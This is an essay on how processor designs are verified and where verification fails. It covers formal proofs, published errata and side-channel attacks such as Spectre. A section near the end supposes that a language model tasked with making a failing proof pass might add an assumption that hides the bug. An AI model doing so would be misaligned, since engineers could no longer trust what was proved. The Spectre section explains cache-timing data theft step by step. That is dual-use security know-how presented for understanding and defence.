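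Testing missed the error mainly because only about one random division in 9 billion reached a missing entry. Even at a thousand simulated divisions a second, 9 billion would take more than 100 days. The Pentium also had a built-in test for this table, which read every entry and compared a checksum with the expected value. The faulty chips passed because the test checked whether the table held the values its designers had intended, and those values were wrong.

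Intel's staff had found the error in May 1994 and quietly corrected later chips. After Nicely's discovery became public, Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, which cost it 475 million dollars. Most wrong answers were off only in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, and Nicely may have been the only person who noticed the error in real work.

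Bar Kama and Kaivola, who both work at Intel, write in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) that the company has long concentrated on formal verification of its arithmetic circuits. Intel began with a research project on the Pentium Pro and has used formal verification routinely since the Pentium 4 in 1999.

### Asking for an input that goes wrong

Engineers use a formal tool to look for an input that produces a wrong answer, instead of choosing inputs to try themselves. The tool either finds one or proves that there is none.

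The one-bit cell from the 64-bit adder is small enough to follow by hand. With inputs a, b and an incoming carry c, the reference version gives a sum of 1 for an odd number of 1s and a carry of 1 for at least two. Suppose a designer builds the cell from an intermediate signal p, which is 1 when a and b differ:

- p = a XOR b
- sum = p XOR c
- carry = (a AND b) OR (p AND c)

To compare the two versions, an engineer connects them to the same three inputs and adds a few gates whose output D is 1 if the sums or the carries differ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values of a, b and c that make D equal 1.

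The sums agree because XOR of three bits is 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1. The carries also agree. If a and b are equal, p is 0 and the designer's carry equals a. The reference carry also equals a, because at least two of the three inputs have that value. If a and b differ, p is 1 and the designer's carry equals c. The reference carry also equals c, because exactly one of a and b is 1. D is therefore always 0, and the solver reports that no input makes D equal 1.

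If the designer had typed p = a OR b by mistake, the solver would return a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, where the sum is 1 instead of 0. The carry would still be right, because it is 1 whenever a and b are both 1, whatever the value of p. The solver can distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one without any information about what the designer intended.

"None exists" means that the two versions give the same outputs for all eight inputs. It doesn't mean that the reference is correct, the cell is fast enough, or the wires around it go to the right places. Engineers could check eight cases without a solver, but they can ask the same question about a simple 64-bit adder and a fast one, which have 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs. The solver can often answer it by analyzing the structure of the circuits instead of trying every pair. The equivalence checks between RTL and gates work this way.

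### Circuits with memory

In a circuit with memory, an error may appear only after a series of events. Bounded model checking deals with this by making one copy of the circuit for each clock cycle and feeding the stored values from each copy into the next. The solver then looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks a stated rule within, say, 30 cycles. If it finds none, the rule holds for 30 cycles from the chosen starting point, but the check would miss an error that first appears later, such as a wrong sum on the hundredth cycle.

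Induction can remove the limit. Engineers prove that the rule holds at the start, and that if it holds before a step, it also holds after that step. For the Pentium, the rule could be that p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Trying to prove this for a single step would have immediately exposed a missing table entry, however rarely real divisions reach it.

It would also have flagged the 11 harmless gaps, since it covers every remainder that obeys the rule, including remainders that never occur. *Effective Pre-Silicon Verification of Processor Cores* (Ganesan, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example of such a false alarm. A memory stores each word with a parity bit, an extra bit that must match the data. If the tool may start from any state, it can start with a parity bit that is already wrong and then report the memory as faulty. Engineers have to rule out impossible starting states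 by finding and proving further facts about the circuit, called invariants.

Intel's main method is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire. A symbolic simulator can also put a variable on a wire, so an AND gate with inputs a and b produces the expression "a AND b". One run covers every combination of values for a and b. The simulator can also mark a wire's value as unknown, which lets engineers leave out the parts of the circuit that don't matter to the operation they are checking.

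In theorem proving, people write the argument and a computer checks every step. The proof that a chain of correct one-bit cells adds correctly at any length is one example. *Microcode Verification* describes a larger one, in which engineers proved theorems about short sequences of a processor's internal instructions, combined them into theorems about whole subroutines, and connected these with proofs about the hardware. Theorem provers can handle problems that automatic tools can't, but using them requires specialists, and companies struggle to hire enough.

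### Proof instead of testing at Intel

Intel engineers went furthest with the Core i7, relying mainly on proof to check the part of the core that carries out computations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that they still used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but dropped the usual random testing aimed at coverage goals.

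This part, the execution cluster, is one of four large parts of the core. It carries out more than 2,700 internal instructions, some of which have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of input data. For each instruction, the engineers wrote a formal specification and proved that the circuit's result matched it. They also proved that the control logic behaved as these proofs assumed, which required an invariant with about 800 components. The work took about 20 person-years. The team was about the size of an ordinary testing team for such a cluster, or slightly larger.

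Three bugs still reached the first silicon. One was a wrong signal for negative infinity, a case the specification had left open. Another lost an update when two threads changed the same setting at once. The engineers had not finished the proofs for that logic when the chip went to the factory. The third made the cluster report the wrong type of error. The cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong. Tests of the full chip caught two further bugs that the proofs should have found. The proofs missed one because the design and its specification contained the same outdated material from an earlier project.

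Kaivola and colleagues point out that no other cluster had so few bugs in silicon. This is impressive, but the comparison is not quite fair, because execution units are mostly self-contained pipelines, for which symbolic simulation works especially well, and the team had years of experience and reusable proofs from earlier processors. The project shows that proof can replace most testing for a large block of a commercial chip under favourable conditions. It did not cover the caches, the logic that schedules instructions, or the rest of the chip. Bar Kama and Kaivola report that by 2021 the same approach was standard practice at Intel for execution clusters with more than 5,000 internal instructions.

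To find an invariant, an engineer has to work out why the circuit never enters some bad state, a skill that Kaivola and colleagues call "something of a black art". A finished proof therefore contains a good deal of the team's understanding of the design in a form that a computer can recheck every week, even if nobody remembers all 800 components.

### Specifications that a computer can run

Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies, wanted a method that would work for many different cores. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the method it developed. A bounded model checker starts with an empty pipeline, may send any instructions through it for a number of cycles, and then runs the instruction under test. The engineers extract the register values just before and just after that instruction and compare the change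 with what the ISA specifies. For an ADD instruction, a few lines of code check that the destination register now contains the sum of the two source registers.

Even this simple check can find errors in how instructions affect one another, as well as broken adders, because the model checker can vary what runs before the addition. In one Arm processor, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. Triggering this error took at least five correctly aligned instructions. In another case, the decoder wrongly marked an instruction as one that the processor could merge with its neighbour. Arm had tests to check that such merging happened when it should, but tests are poor at showing that it never happens when it shouldn't.

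Arm used ISA-Formal on eight processors, from small microcontrollers to 64-bit cores that execute instructions out of order, and found bugs in every one that would have been hard to find with simulation. The method covers whole instruction pipelines, more than the execution cluster that Intel verified, but its guarantee is weaker because it applies only to instruction sequences up to a certain length. A complete check of a core would also have to cover instruction fetching, exceptions and memory management.

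Both projects depended on formal specifications. Arm's architecture manual for its larger processors has more than 2,500 pages, so Reid and colleagues wrote software that translates the manual's formal descriptions of instructions into a form the model checker accepts. They first tested these descriptions with billions of instructions. The model checker then found errors in both the descriptions and the processors (Reid 2016, *Verifying against the official ARM specification*).

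RISC-V has a similar resource written in Sail, a language for describing exactly what each instruction does. In 2020 the organisation behind RISC-V chose a Sail model as its official executable reference. Anyone proposing a new extension now has to add it to the model, although the organisation has sometimes granted exceptions. Design teams can therefore share one specification and correct it together, but they also share any mistakes that remain in it.

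### Checking a processor against itself

Symbolic QED avoids the need to write most of the specification. It divides the processor's registers into two halves with the same starting values and runs every instruction twice, once on each half. In a correct processor, the two halves should always end up the same, even if the copies run at different moments. A model checker searches for a sequence of instructions after which they differ.

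Singh, Devarajegowda and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic QED Pre-silicon Verification for Automotive Microcontroller Cores*, tried Symbolic QED on 16 versions of three cores that the chipmaker Infineon had used in products for cars. Together with separate checks of single instructions, it found every logic bug that Infineon had recorded. Setup took 8 person-weeks for the first design, compared with 17 person-months for Infineon's own random simulation and formal checks. For each later design, it took 2 person-days, compared with 4 to 7 person-months.

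There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The cores are tiny, with about 70,000 gates and a two-stage pipeline. The company didn't record bugs that designers found with their own early tests. Some members of the team had developed Symbolic QED. The published percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the comparison involves only about 14 bugs.

The single-instruction checks were necessary because the method can't detect an error that affects both copies equally. If an adder computed a OR b instead of a + b, both copies would give 1 for 1 + 1. These checks found 28.6 per cent of the bugs.

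The company's older formal checks did much worse, catching none of the recorded bugs, all of which random simulation had found. One reason was that engineers had added assumptions to stop the checks from producing so many false alarms. For example, a check of the ADD instruction would fail if an earlier branch cancelled the addition, so they added the assumption that no branch was under way. With many such assumptions, some properties no longer covered the cases in which the bugs occurred, so the tool's proofs were correct but established less than the engineers thought.

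### A proof for a whole small core

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, February 2025) proved that a complete core always exchanges the same data with memory as its specification requires, however long it runs. In this respect, it went further than the projects above.

CHERIoT-Ibex is an open-source 32-bit processor from Microsoft for small devices. It attaches limits to every memory address a program uses, which set the region the program may access and what it may do there. A program can narrow these limits but must never be able to widen them. The processor stores the limits in compressed form, which makes the circuits harder to design correctly.

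The researchers automatically translated the Sail specification into a language that a commercial proof tool accepts. They proved that the core changes its registers exactly as the specification requires for each type of instruction. They also proved that nothing changes the registers between instructions, so each instruction starts from the state the last one left. Therefore, if the core and the specification start in the same state, they continue to match indefinitely. A separate proof shows that the core never gets stuck, provided that memory responds within a set time.

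They found about 30 bugs. Four of them let a program widen its own access to memory, which would have defeated the purpose of the design.

This result comes closer than ordinary testing to showing that a chip does nothing unintended. If the core contained the adder imagined earlier, which switches off memory protection for one pair of inputs, the proof would fail because the core could make a memory access that the specification forbids. The proof would not necessarily rule out an adder that reveals the same inputs through its timing or power use, since neither is part of what the core exchanges with memory.

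CHERIoT-Ibex is a simple core, not a whole SoC. It has a three-stage pipeline but no branch predictor, virtual memory or cache of its own, the mechanisms that make fast processors hard to understand. *End to End Formal Verification of the CHERIoT-ibex Processor* (Melham, 2024) presents the project as part of a programme to verify increasingly complex processors of this kind, and gives the relative simplicity of RISC-V as a reason for attempting full proofs. The result gives no evidence that the same methods would work on a server processor, let alone an AI accelerator with several kinds of core.

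### Where proofs stop

A specification may be wrong. Translating it automatically from an official document helps, because many people use and test the same text, but some of the bugs in the automotive study were in the specification too. A specification may also leave some results undefined. Designers like this because it allows smaller and faster circuits, but Bar Kama and Kaivola found that some instructions with undefined results could return data left behind by earlier instructions.

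Another limit is the number of states, which doubles with every bit a circuit stores. Tools don't go through the states one by one, but the work can still grow too fast for them. Ganesan and colleagues cite a study in which a bounded model checker could cover only about 30 clock cycles of a large SoC in 24 hours. At 5 GHz, that is 6 nanoseconds of operation. Such a checker would miss a hidden function that waited for a particular series of 256 instructions, unless it happened to start near the end of the series.

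Ganesan and colleagues let the solver start from any state, with restrictions to prevent false alarms, and found previously unknown bugs in open-source RISC-V cores. Their work covered only single cores, not systems in which several cores share memory. Intel's engineers had to divide even the proofs for multiplication and division into smaller steps.

Proofs about one block also depend on assumptions about its neighbours. If a neighbouring block breaks an assumption, the proof remains valid as mathematics but no longer describes the chip. Kaivola and colleagues converted all their assumptions about neighbouring blocks into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the full chip, and had to correct many of the assumptions as a result. These checks are a sensible precaution, but like other tests they can only catch errors in the cases that are simulated. A typical simulation of the full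 Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second. All the simulations before manufacture, run on a large server farm, covered no more than a few minutes of one real processor's operation.

Finally, a proof about RTL concerns a description of the chip, and the physical chip may differ from it. Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at certain temperatures, voltages and speeds because the layout left too little electrical margin. Proving the multiplier's logic correct would not have prevented this. Conversely, the Pentium's built-in test could detect a broken transistor in the division table but not an error in the table's design. Engineers need to check both the design and the physical chip, which can also develop faults after years of use.

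### If a language model writes the proof

Ploix and colleagues found nearly all their invariants by hand. They ran a proof, studied why it failed, added a fact about the circuit and tried again. A language model could do some of this work without making the result less trustworthy, because a checked proof is equally valid whether a person or a program wrote it. If the model proposes a false invariant, the proof tool will fail to prove it, and the engineers will lose only time.

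The same is not true of specifications and assumptions, because the tool accepts them as given. A language model that had to make a failing proof succeed could add an assumption that excludes the case in which the chip is wrong, as human engineers did in the automotive study. If two assumptions contradicted each other, no input would satisfy both, and the tool could "prove" anything, including that 1 + 1 = 1. So even if people never read the proof, they would still have to read and understand the statement that the tool proved and every assumption it used. These might take a few lines for a single addition, but may take thousands of pages for an entire large processor.

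### Proving less than the whole chip

The usual reply to these limits is that proofs about parts of a chip are useful even without a proof of the whole. For example, it helps to prove that the divider is correct even if nobody has proved anything about the cache. When Arm added a new cache for decoded instructions to its Cortex-A77 processor, it used formal verification on that block alongside its other methods. Agrawal's *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU* reports that formal verification found bugs both early and late in the project.

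Kaivola and colleagues are less enthusiastic about partial use of formal verification. If a team already tests a block thoroughly, they argue, a small amount of formal verification finds nothing new, and a large amount finds only a few extra bugs at considerable cost. The team also cannot reduce its testing much, because random tests aimed at one feature often expose problems in another. They also say Intel had mostly limited such extra proofs to places where a missed bug would be especially visible and expensive.

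Division is a good candidate for proof because its correct result is easy to state, it takes place in one part of the chip, and random tests can miss errors in it. The rule that a program must never widen its own access to memory is another good candidate, because it is short and a single violation could undo the security of everything that runs on the processor. It is harder to know what to prove about a large SoC as a whole, because engineers may not be able to list in advance all the ways its blocks should not affect one another.

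## Design errors that manufacturers have published

Some errors survive testing and proof, and manufacturers publish many of them in lists of errata. In the guide to its EPYC 9005 server processors, AMD (2025) defines an erratum as a deviation from the product's specification. Intel's *Specification Update* calls errata "design defects or errors" and tells hardware and software makers to assume that every chip of a given stepping (version of the silicon) has all the errata listed for that stepping. Errata are therefore flaws in the design rather than defects in individual chips.

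### How to read an erratum

Erratum BU24, in another *Specification Update* from Intel, is a typical entry. The trigger is software changing a page's memory type, which controls how the processor treats that block of memory. The context is several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) using the page without being made to wait for one another. The effect is that loads may happen in the wrong order. Suppose one thread writes a result and then sets a flag to show that it is ready. A second thread that loads the flag and then the result should never get the new flag with the old result, but on this chip it might. The workaround is for programmers to make sure that nothing is using the page before they change its type. Intel says it has not seen the error with any commercial software.

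The entry begins "Under complex microarchitectural conditions". AMD often writes "Under a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions". Both phrases mean that the listed steps alone are not enough to cause the error. Something the ISA doesn't describe must also happen inside the chip, so a programmer could repeat the steps many times without seeing the error. Readers can't learn from either phrase which mechanisms are involved, how often the conditions occur, or whether an attacker could cause them deliberately.

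Gabriele Svelto, in *In the early days of personal computing CPU bugs were so rare*, translates Intel's phrase as "a state we had not anticipated we could end up in". Svelto sorts through Firefox crash reports and says he regularly finds processor bugs in them. In one crash, the processor seems to have returned old data from an earlier load. He exaggerates in saying the phrase appears in every known issue, since many entries give an exact trigger. His translation is probably right about what the designers knew before the chip went on sale, but they may have understood the error fully by the time they published it. AMD could hardly call the conditions "highly specific" if its engineers had no idea what they were. A company may leave out the details because customers can't observe internal timing, or because the details would help competitors and attackers. The phrase is therefore weak evidence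 about how well the manufacturer understands its chip now.

Some entries give little detail. In erratum 1468 for the EPYC 7002 series, AMD (2023) reports that the stack pointer, a register that programs use to find their working data, may be corrupted under certain conditions. The system may then "behave unpredictably", and AMD says that system software may contain the workaround. Customers can't tell what triggers the error or what the workaround changes. Other errors depend on physical conditions as well as logic. Erratum BU93 in Intel's *Specification Update*, which can make a system hang in a deep power-saving state, depends partly on the operating temperature.

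Manufacturers can work around some errors with new microcode. Svelto explains that microcode can switch off a faulty circuit or, if two operations fail when run back to back, delay the second by a cycle. Both workarounds slow the chip somewhat. Microcode can rarely fix a bug in the circuits that limit the clock speed. Engineers commonly design new performance features so that microcode can turn them off, which suggests they expect to have missed some bugs, even if they don't know where.

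### The RemembERR study

*RemembERR* (Solt, Jattke and Razavi, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to find patterns in these lists. It covers every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, 2,563 entries in all. Many entries described the same error in different documents, or twice in the same one. To merge these duplicates, the researchers used software to compare titles and inspected the matches by hand.

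| Manufacturer | Entries | Unique errata | No suggested workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 | 35.9% |
| AMD | 506 | 385 | 28.1% |
| Total | 2,563 | 1,128 | |

For *RemembERR*, two researchers then independently classified each erratum's triggers, contexts and effects, using 60 categories. A program highlighted relevant words and filtered out categories that clearly didn't apply. The two agreed more than 80 per cent of the time at first, and settled the rest over seven rounds of discussion that took each of them about 30 hours. They could only classify what the companies had written. If a company named one trigger and described another only as "complex conditions", the error will look simpler in the database than it was.

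They found that 49 per cent of the errata need at least two different kinds of trigger. Such errors are hard to find by chance, because if each of two independent triggers occurs in one test in a thousand, both occur in only one test in a million. A test has to produce all the triggers but needs to detect only one of the effects, such as a wrong register value. The most frequent triggers were writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling to save power. This fits the power-saving fault that Ampere's engineers found in their cache.

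*RemembERR* rightly concludes that tests with a single condition miss almost half of all documented bugs, but companies also run constrained-random tests, which combine conditions. Errata are by definition the errors that a company's tests failed to catch in time, so the share that need several triggers, 49 per cent, may be different among all design errors. The other 51 per cent are in some ways more surprising, because they got through testing even though they need only one kind of trigger.

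The study also reports that more than two thirds of errata occur in virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real machine) or need System Management Mode, a special mode for firmware. This seems too high for errata in general, since only five of the 45 titles in AMD's EPYC 9005 list mention a "guest", the usual term for a virtual machine. The figure may apply only to errata that name a special context.

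Some errors persisted across 11 generations of processors. One explanation is that engineers reuse old logic, as Keller described, and nobody notices the error until later. But companies also keep errors they know about. AMD lists erratum 1155 in its 2019 guide to the EPYC 7002 series and again in its 2025 guide to the EPYC 9005 series. The error makes some devices fail when they use certain memory addresses, and software can avoid the failure by not using those addresses. AMD may well have decided that keeping the error was safer than changing a circuit that otherwise worked.

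Errata without a workaround are often less serious than they sound. Of the 45 errata in the EPYC 9005 list, 13 concern counters and samples that programmers use to measure performance. AMD says one counter "counts incorrectly in unpredictable ways" and offers no workaround. A programmer who relies on it will get bad measurements, but the processor's other results will still be correct. Other errata are more serious. In *SPECS*, Hicks and colleagues (2015) examined 301 errata from seven years of commercial processors and judged 28 of them, about 9 per cent, critical to security.

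More recently, Sun and colleagues put the number of Intel and AMD errata at over 2,600. They probably counted entries, including repeats, because their figure is close to the 2,563 entries in *RemembERR*. It doesn't show that errata have more than doubled since *RemembERR* reported 1,128 unique errors.

### The processor that could hang after 1,044 days

In April 2023 AMD added erratum 1474 to the guide for the EPYC 7002 series. About 1,044 days after the last reset, a core will fail to leave a sleep state called CC6 and then hang. AMD advises restarting the server before then or disabling CC6, and plans no fix. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, Windows stops with an error screen, while Linux shows no obvious symptoms.

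AMD did not explain the number, but outsiders worked out a likely cause. TechPowerUp's *Bug in AMD EPYC "Rome" Processors Puts Them to Sleep* (2023) reports their suggestion that the processor counts time in steps of 10 nanoseconds and stores the count as a 54-bit signed number. One bit is for the sign, so the largest count is just under 2⁵³:

2⁵³ × 10 nanoseconds ≈ 90,072,000 seconds ≈ 1,042.5 days

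The next step would make the count overflow. AMD's figure is about a day and a half longer. A clock running 0.14 per cent slow would account for the difference, and AMD says the time depends on the clock's frequency. The explanation is therefore plausible, though AMD has not confirmed it.

No company would delay a processor for almost three years to test it for that long. Engineers also could not have tested the same period of operation before manufacture, because at the speeds given earlier for a 5 GHz processor, 1,044 days would take about 286 years in emulation and 286,000 years in a software simulator. More random tests would not have helped, since each one normally starts soon after a reset, when the count is low.

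If the outsiders are right, however, engineers could have found the error by setting the counter to just below its limit, putting a core to sleep, waiting for the overflow and trying to wake the core. This test takes a fraction of a second on a real chip and is feasible in simulation. Engineers could also have listed every counter on the chip and calculated when each would overflow. Both methods require someone to suspect that a counter could affect waking. A formal tool that can start from any state, like the one Ganesan and colleagues used, could select a count near the limit without anyone suspecting the counter. Engineers would still have had to include the counter in the proof and ask the tool to prove that a sleeping core always wakes. If the faulty counter is in the power-management firmware, a proof about the RTL alone would have missed it.

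The first public guide for these processors dates from September 2019. A server that started that month and never restarted would have failed in July or August 2022, eight or nine months before AMD published the erratum. Most owners restart their servers more often than that to install updates, so hardly anyone would find the error by using the chip, though any engineer can understand it once someone points it out.

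### Intel's unstable desktop processors

The instability of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors was much harder to explain. By July 2024, reports of the problem had led Intel to publish a statement, which is cited in *GoldenFuzz* (2025), a paper on finding processor bugs with automatically generated tests. After examining returned processors, Intel said that a microcode algorithm was requesting excessively high voltages. It released a microcode update, 0x129, that limited requests above 1.55 volts. Intel called the update a partial mitigation and a preventive measure for processors that did not yet show symptoms. It was still investigating other possible causes and promised more information by the end of August.

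In late September Intel announced that it had found the root cause, as BetaNews' *Intel finally diagnoses the root cause of Core 13th and 14th Gen* (2024) reported. Intel traced the instability to a clock tree circuit, part of the network that carries the clock signal around the core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit too quickly, which changed the clock's duty cycle, the share of each cycle for which the signal is high. At 5 GHz, each half of an evenly divided cycle lasts 0.1 nanoseconds. If the split moved to 45:55, the shorter part would last 0.09 nanoseconds, and a circuit that had to finish its work in that time might be too slow.

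Ageing processors needed a higher minimum voltage to work, presumably because higher voltage makes transistors switch faster. Intel named the problem "Vmin Shift Instability" after this change. Svelto can blame the crashes on too little voltage while Intel blames too much because excessive voltage first damaged the circuit, and the normal voltage was then no longer enough.

Slashdot's *Intel Releases Critical Microcode Fix for 13th and 14th Gen CPU Voltage* lists four contributing factors:

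- motherboards that exceeded Intel's power limits
- an algorithm that allowed high performance to continue at high temperatures
- frequent requests for high voltage by the processor
- microcode that requested high voltage even when the processor had little to do

A second update, 0x12B, dealt with the last of these. Intel later released a third, 0x12F, after a few reports about computers that had run light workloads for several days, and said that the root cause had not changed.

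That may be correct, because a weak circuit can be exposed to damaging conditions in several ways. But it also means that when Intel announced the root cause, it did not yet know every way its microcode could contribute to the damage. Intel first identified excessive voltage, then a particular circuit, and then further operating conditions. It was at least open about the limits of its first fix. Outsiders have less information, and HotHardware's *Intel Details Root Cause Of 14th/13th Gen CPU Instability Issues* called the company "pretty vague about the exact issue".

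Intel's proofs about arithmetic could not have revealed this problem, because the RTL does not describe ageing. Engineers can make sample chips age faster by running them hot and at high voltage, but to catch this fault they would have had to expect the voltages that the microcode requested, including when the processor was almost idle, and the settings that motherboard makers chose. Circuit designers, microcode authors and other companies each controlled part of the cause, so an engineer who knew only the clock circuit, however well, could not have predicted the failures.

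### What the lists leave out

Published errata include only errors that someone has found. The list for AMD's EPYC 7002 series had at least 13 entries in September 2019 and 39 by April 2023, so customers had been using the processors for some time before AMD published most of the list. AMD's list for the EPYC 9005 series grew by 19 entries between January and July 2025. When a list stops growing, there may be few errors left, or fewer people may be looking because the product is old.

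Manufacturers may also know about errors that they have not published. Intel states in a standard notice that "current characterized errata are available on request", but doesn't say what happens to errors it hasn't yet characterised. AMD states that it has no obligation to update its guides, and that it may have deleted or renumbered errata it has reconsidered. Small mistakes can also go unlisted. *A few CPU hardware bugs* describes a Core i5 processor that identifies itself as an "Intel(R) ore(TM)", without the C, although the firmware may have caused this. Published descriptions can also understate an error's effects. After reproducing AMD's erratum 1386, in which registers may return to earlier values, Google warned of possible crashes and leaked secrets, neither of which AMD mentions.

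The 743 unique errata for Intel and 385 for AMD don't show that Intel's designs are worse, because the companies sold different numbers of designs to different numbers of customers, who had different chances of finding errors. Each company also decides which errors to list, so a count of published errors can make a more open company look less competent. When Intel launched the Pentium Pro in the 1990s, Linley Gwennap of Microprocessor Report noted that it published 30 errata within days, while its main competitors "continue to hide their problems".

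The lists also do not show how many errors engineers caught before release. According to a 2002 talk cited in MIT's *Fuzzing* course slides, engineers introduced about 8,000 bugs while designing the Pentium 4. Smruti Sarangi wrote a few years later that almost every modern processor had tens or even hundreds of published design errors. If the Pentium 4 was typical in this respect, engineers removed the great majority of its known errors before it went on sale.

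What counts as an erratum depends on the specification. Intel also publishes "specification changes", so a company can sometimes resolve a mismatch by changing the document instead of the chip. Manufacturers also have no reason to list behavior that the specification neither requires nor forbids, such as taking slightly longer to process some secret values than others, because it doesn't deviate from the specification.

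## What security researchers have found in chips on sale

Security researchers look for things a chip does that its specification doesn't mention. They usually have only the finished chip and the public manuals, so a function that surprises them may be familiar to the engineers who built it. Whether the manufacturer already knew is therefore a separate question for each discovery.

### How Spectre works

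A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Caches, which hold data in lines of typically 64 or 128 bytes, avoid most of these waits. When a program still has to wait for a value that determines which branch to take, the processor saves its registers and starts down the more likely path. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores the registers, so the abandoned work doesn't change the program's results.

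However, the processor does not restore the cache. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that an attacker can use this to steal data. In their basic example, a victim program checks that x is not beyond the end of a list, then looks up entry x. The attacker, who can choose x, first supplies valid values until the branch predictor predicts that the check will succeed. The attacker then makes sure that the list's length is not in the cache and supplies an x that is far too large. While the processor waits for the length, it proceeds as if the check had succeeded and reads whatever lies at that position in memory, perhaps one byte of a password.

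The attacker can't see this byte, and the processor will soon discard it. But in a vulnerable program, the next instruction uses the byte to choose a second address to read. A byte has 256 possible values, so this second read can go to any of 256 places, each in its own cache line. If the byte is 83, the processor loads line 83 into the cache. The attacker cleared all 256 lines from the cache beforehand, and now times a read from each. The read from line 83 is fast and the other 255 are slow, which tells the attacker that the byte is 83. By repeating this with other values of x, the attacker can read the victim's memory byte by byte.

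Another version misdirects jumps. The processor predicts where a jump will lead by looking up the jump instruction's address in a table. Kocher and colleagues found that two jumps can share an entry if the lowest 20 bits of their addresses match, as they do when the jumps are exactly 1,048,576 bytes apart. An attacker can fill the entry from a separate program and make the victim speculatively execute code the attacker chooses. *SoK* (2021) adds that processors make exploitable guesses about data, such as whether a load needs the value from an earlier store.

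### Why no test failed

A chip vulnerable to Spectre can still return every result its specification requires. A lockstep comparison with a reference model finds no mismatch in registers or memory, because the processor has undone the changes its wrong guess made to them. The model also has no cache to compare with the chip's. A proof that every instruction changes the registers correctly would also succeed, because the ISA does not specify how long a read may take.

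Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed a processor's wrong guesses were harmless for security, because the processor undoes their results. Processor designers knew that abandoned instructions leave data in the cache, an effect Ampere's engineers later added to their performance model. Researchers had also been publishing attacks based on cache timing for years. Nearly everyone seems to have missed what an attacker could do by combining the two. The attack worked on processors from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm, so the whole industry probably missed the danger, not just one team. Some engineers may have seen it and kept quiet, but the paper contains no evidence of that.

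Meltdown, which researchers disclosed at about the same time, gets past memory protection more directly. An ordinary program may not read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. On the affected processors, a forbidden read caused an error, as the ISA requires. But before the error took effect, the processor passed the data to the instructions that followed, which could leave the same kind of trace in the cache. The attacker doesn't need a wrong branch prediction or a victim program with suitable code.

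Meltdown is therefore closer to an ordinary design flaw than Spectre is. Some IBM processors had the flaw, and Arm listed its Cortex-A75 core as vulnerable, although Kocher and colleagues describe Meltdown as specific to Intel. AMD's processors did not have it, and their designers may have foreseen the danger or may have been lucky. Operating systems could stop Meltdown by hiding the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. That does not stop Spectre, because the victim reads only memory it is allowed to read. Makeshift countermeasures to Spectre were possible for some processors, but Kocher and colleagues thought a sound solution would also require ISAs to state what a chip may and may not leak.

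### Testing against a leakage contract

Researchers call such a statement a leakage contract. A contract might, for example, allow other programs on the chip to learn which addresses a program uses but not the data stored there. More exactly, if two inputs to a program produce the same permitted leaks, an observer must not be able to tell the two runs apart.

*Revizor* (2021) describes a tool that tests finished processors against such contracts. It writes a random program, runs it on the processor with many random inputs, and records which cache lines each run affects. It then runs the same program and inputs on a simple model that lists the permitted leaks. Suppose the contract permits only addresses to leak. In two runs, the program uses the same addresses, but one byte it reads is 5 in the first run and 9 in the second. If the runs leave different traces in the cache, the processor has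 leaked information about that byte. The model doesn't have to predict the cache's contents, so researchers can test a complicated processor without seeing its design. The tool found Spectre, other known leaks and some new variants on Intel processors.

In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues extended the tool to test the boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines. They ran almost 30 million random programs on three Intel and three AMD processors, taking more than 20 billion measurements over 88 machine-days.

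Crossing these boundaries made the measurements noisy, because each crossing runs microcode and the researchers did not know what that microcode does. Even identical inputs could give different traces, so the researchers compared how often each trace occurred. They started with 15 measurements per input and took up to 320 if there seemed to be a difference, after which only two false alarms remained.

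The tool detected all six known types of leak that the experiment could expose, and four new ones. In two of the new leaks, AMD processors speculatively executed instructions that they should have refused, which revealed the contents of configuration registers. These registers hold little of value, and AMD decided not to fix the leaks. But AMD had wrongly claimed in a white paper that its processors were not vulnerable to this type of leak.

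The other two leaks were more serious, and the researchers found both on a Zen 4 processor. One let a virtual machine read another's data, bit by bit, if the data was in the cache. That matters in cloud data centres, where unrelated customers share a processor. The other let an ordinary program read roughly the last 32 values that the processor had stored, including values stored by the kernel. When Oleksenko and colleagues wrote their paper, they had a short program whose speed depended on another virtual machine's data, but they still did not know the root cause of that leak.

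### AMD's explanation, and what it left out

AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) explained the leaks in July 2025, 13 months after the researchers had reported them. To find data in the cache quickly, the core compares a short hash of the address, called a microtag, before it has the full address. When two addresses share a microtag, the core may treat a load as complete even though the data in that part of the cache belongs to someone else, which AMD calls a "false completion". Instructions that depend on the load can then start with the wrong data before the core detects the mistake and repeats the load. Something similar can happen in the queue of values waiting to be stored.

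AMD says that loads and stores which receive the wrong data in this way do not touch the cache, so the technique used in Spectre can't recover that data. The data can still affect how long other instructions take. AMD's designers clearly knew about false completions, because they built circuits to detect and repair them. They may have blocked access to the cache for security reasons. If they missed something, it was most likely that the remaining timing differences were large enough to measure.

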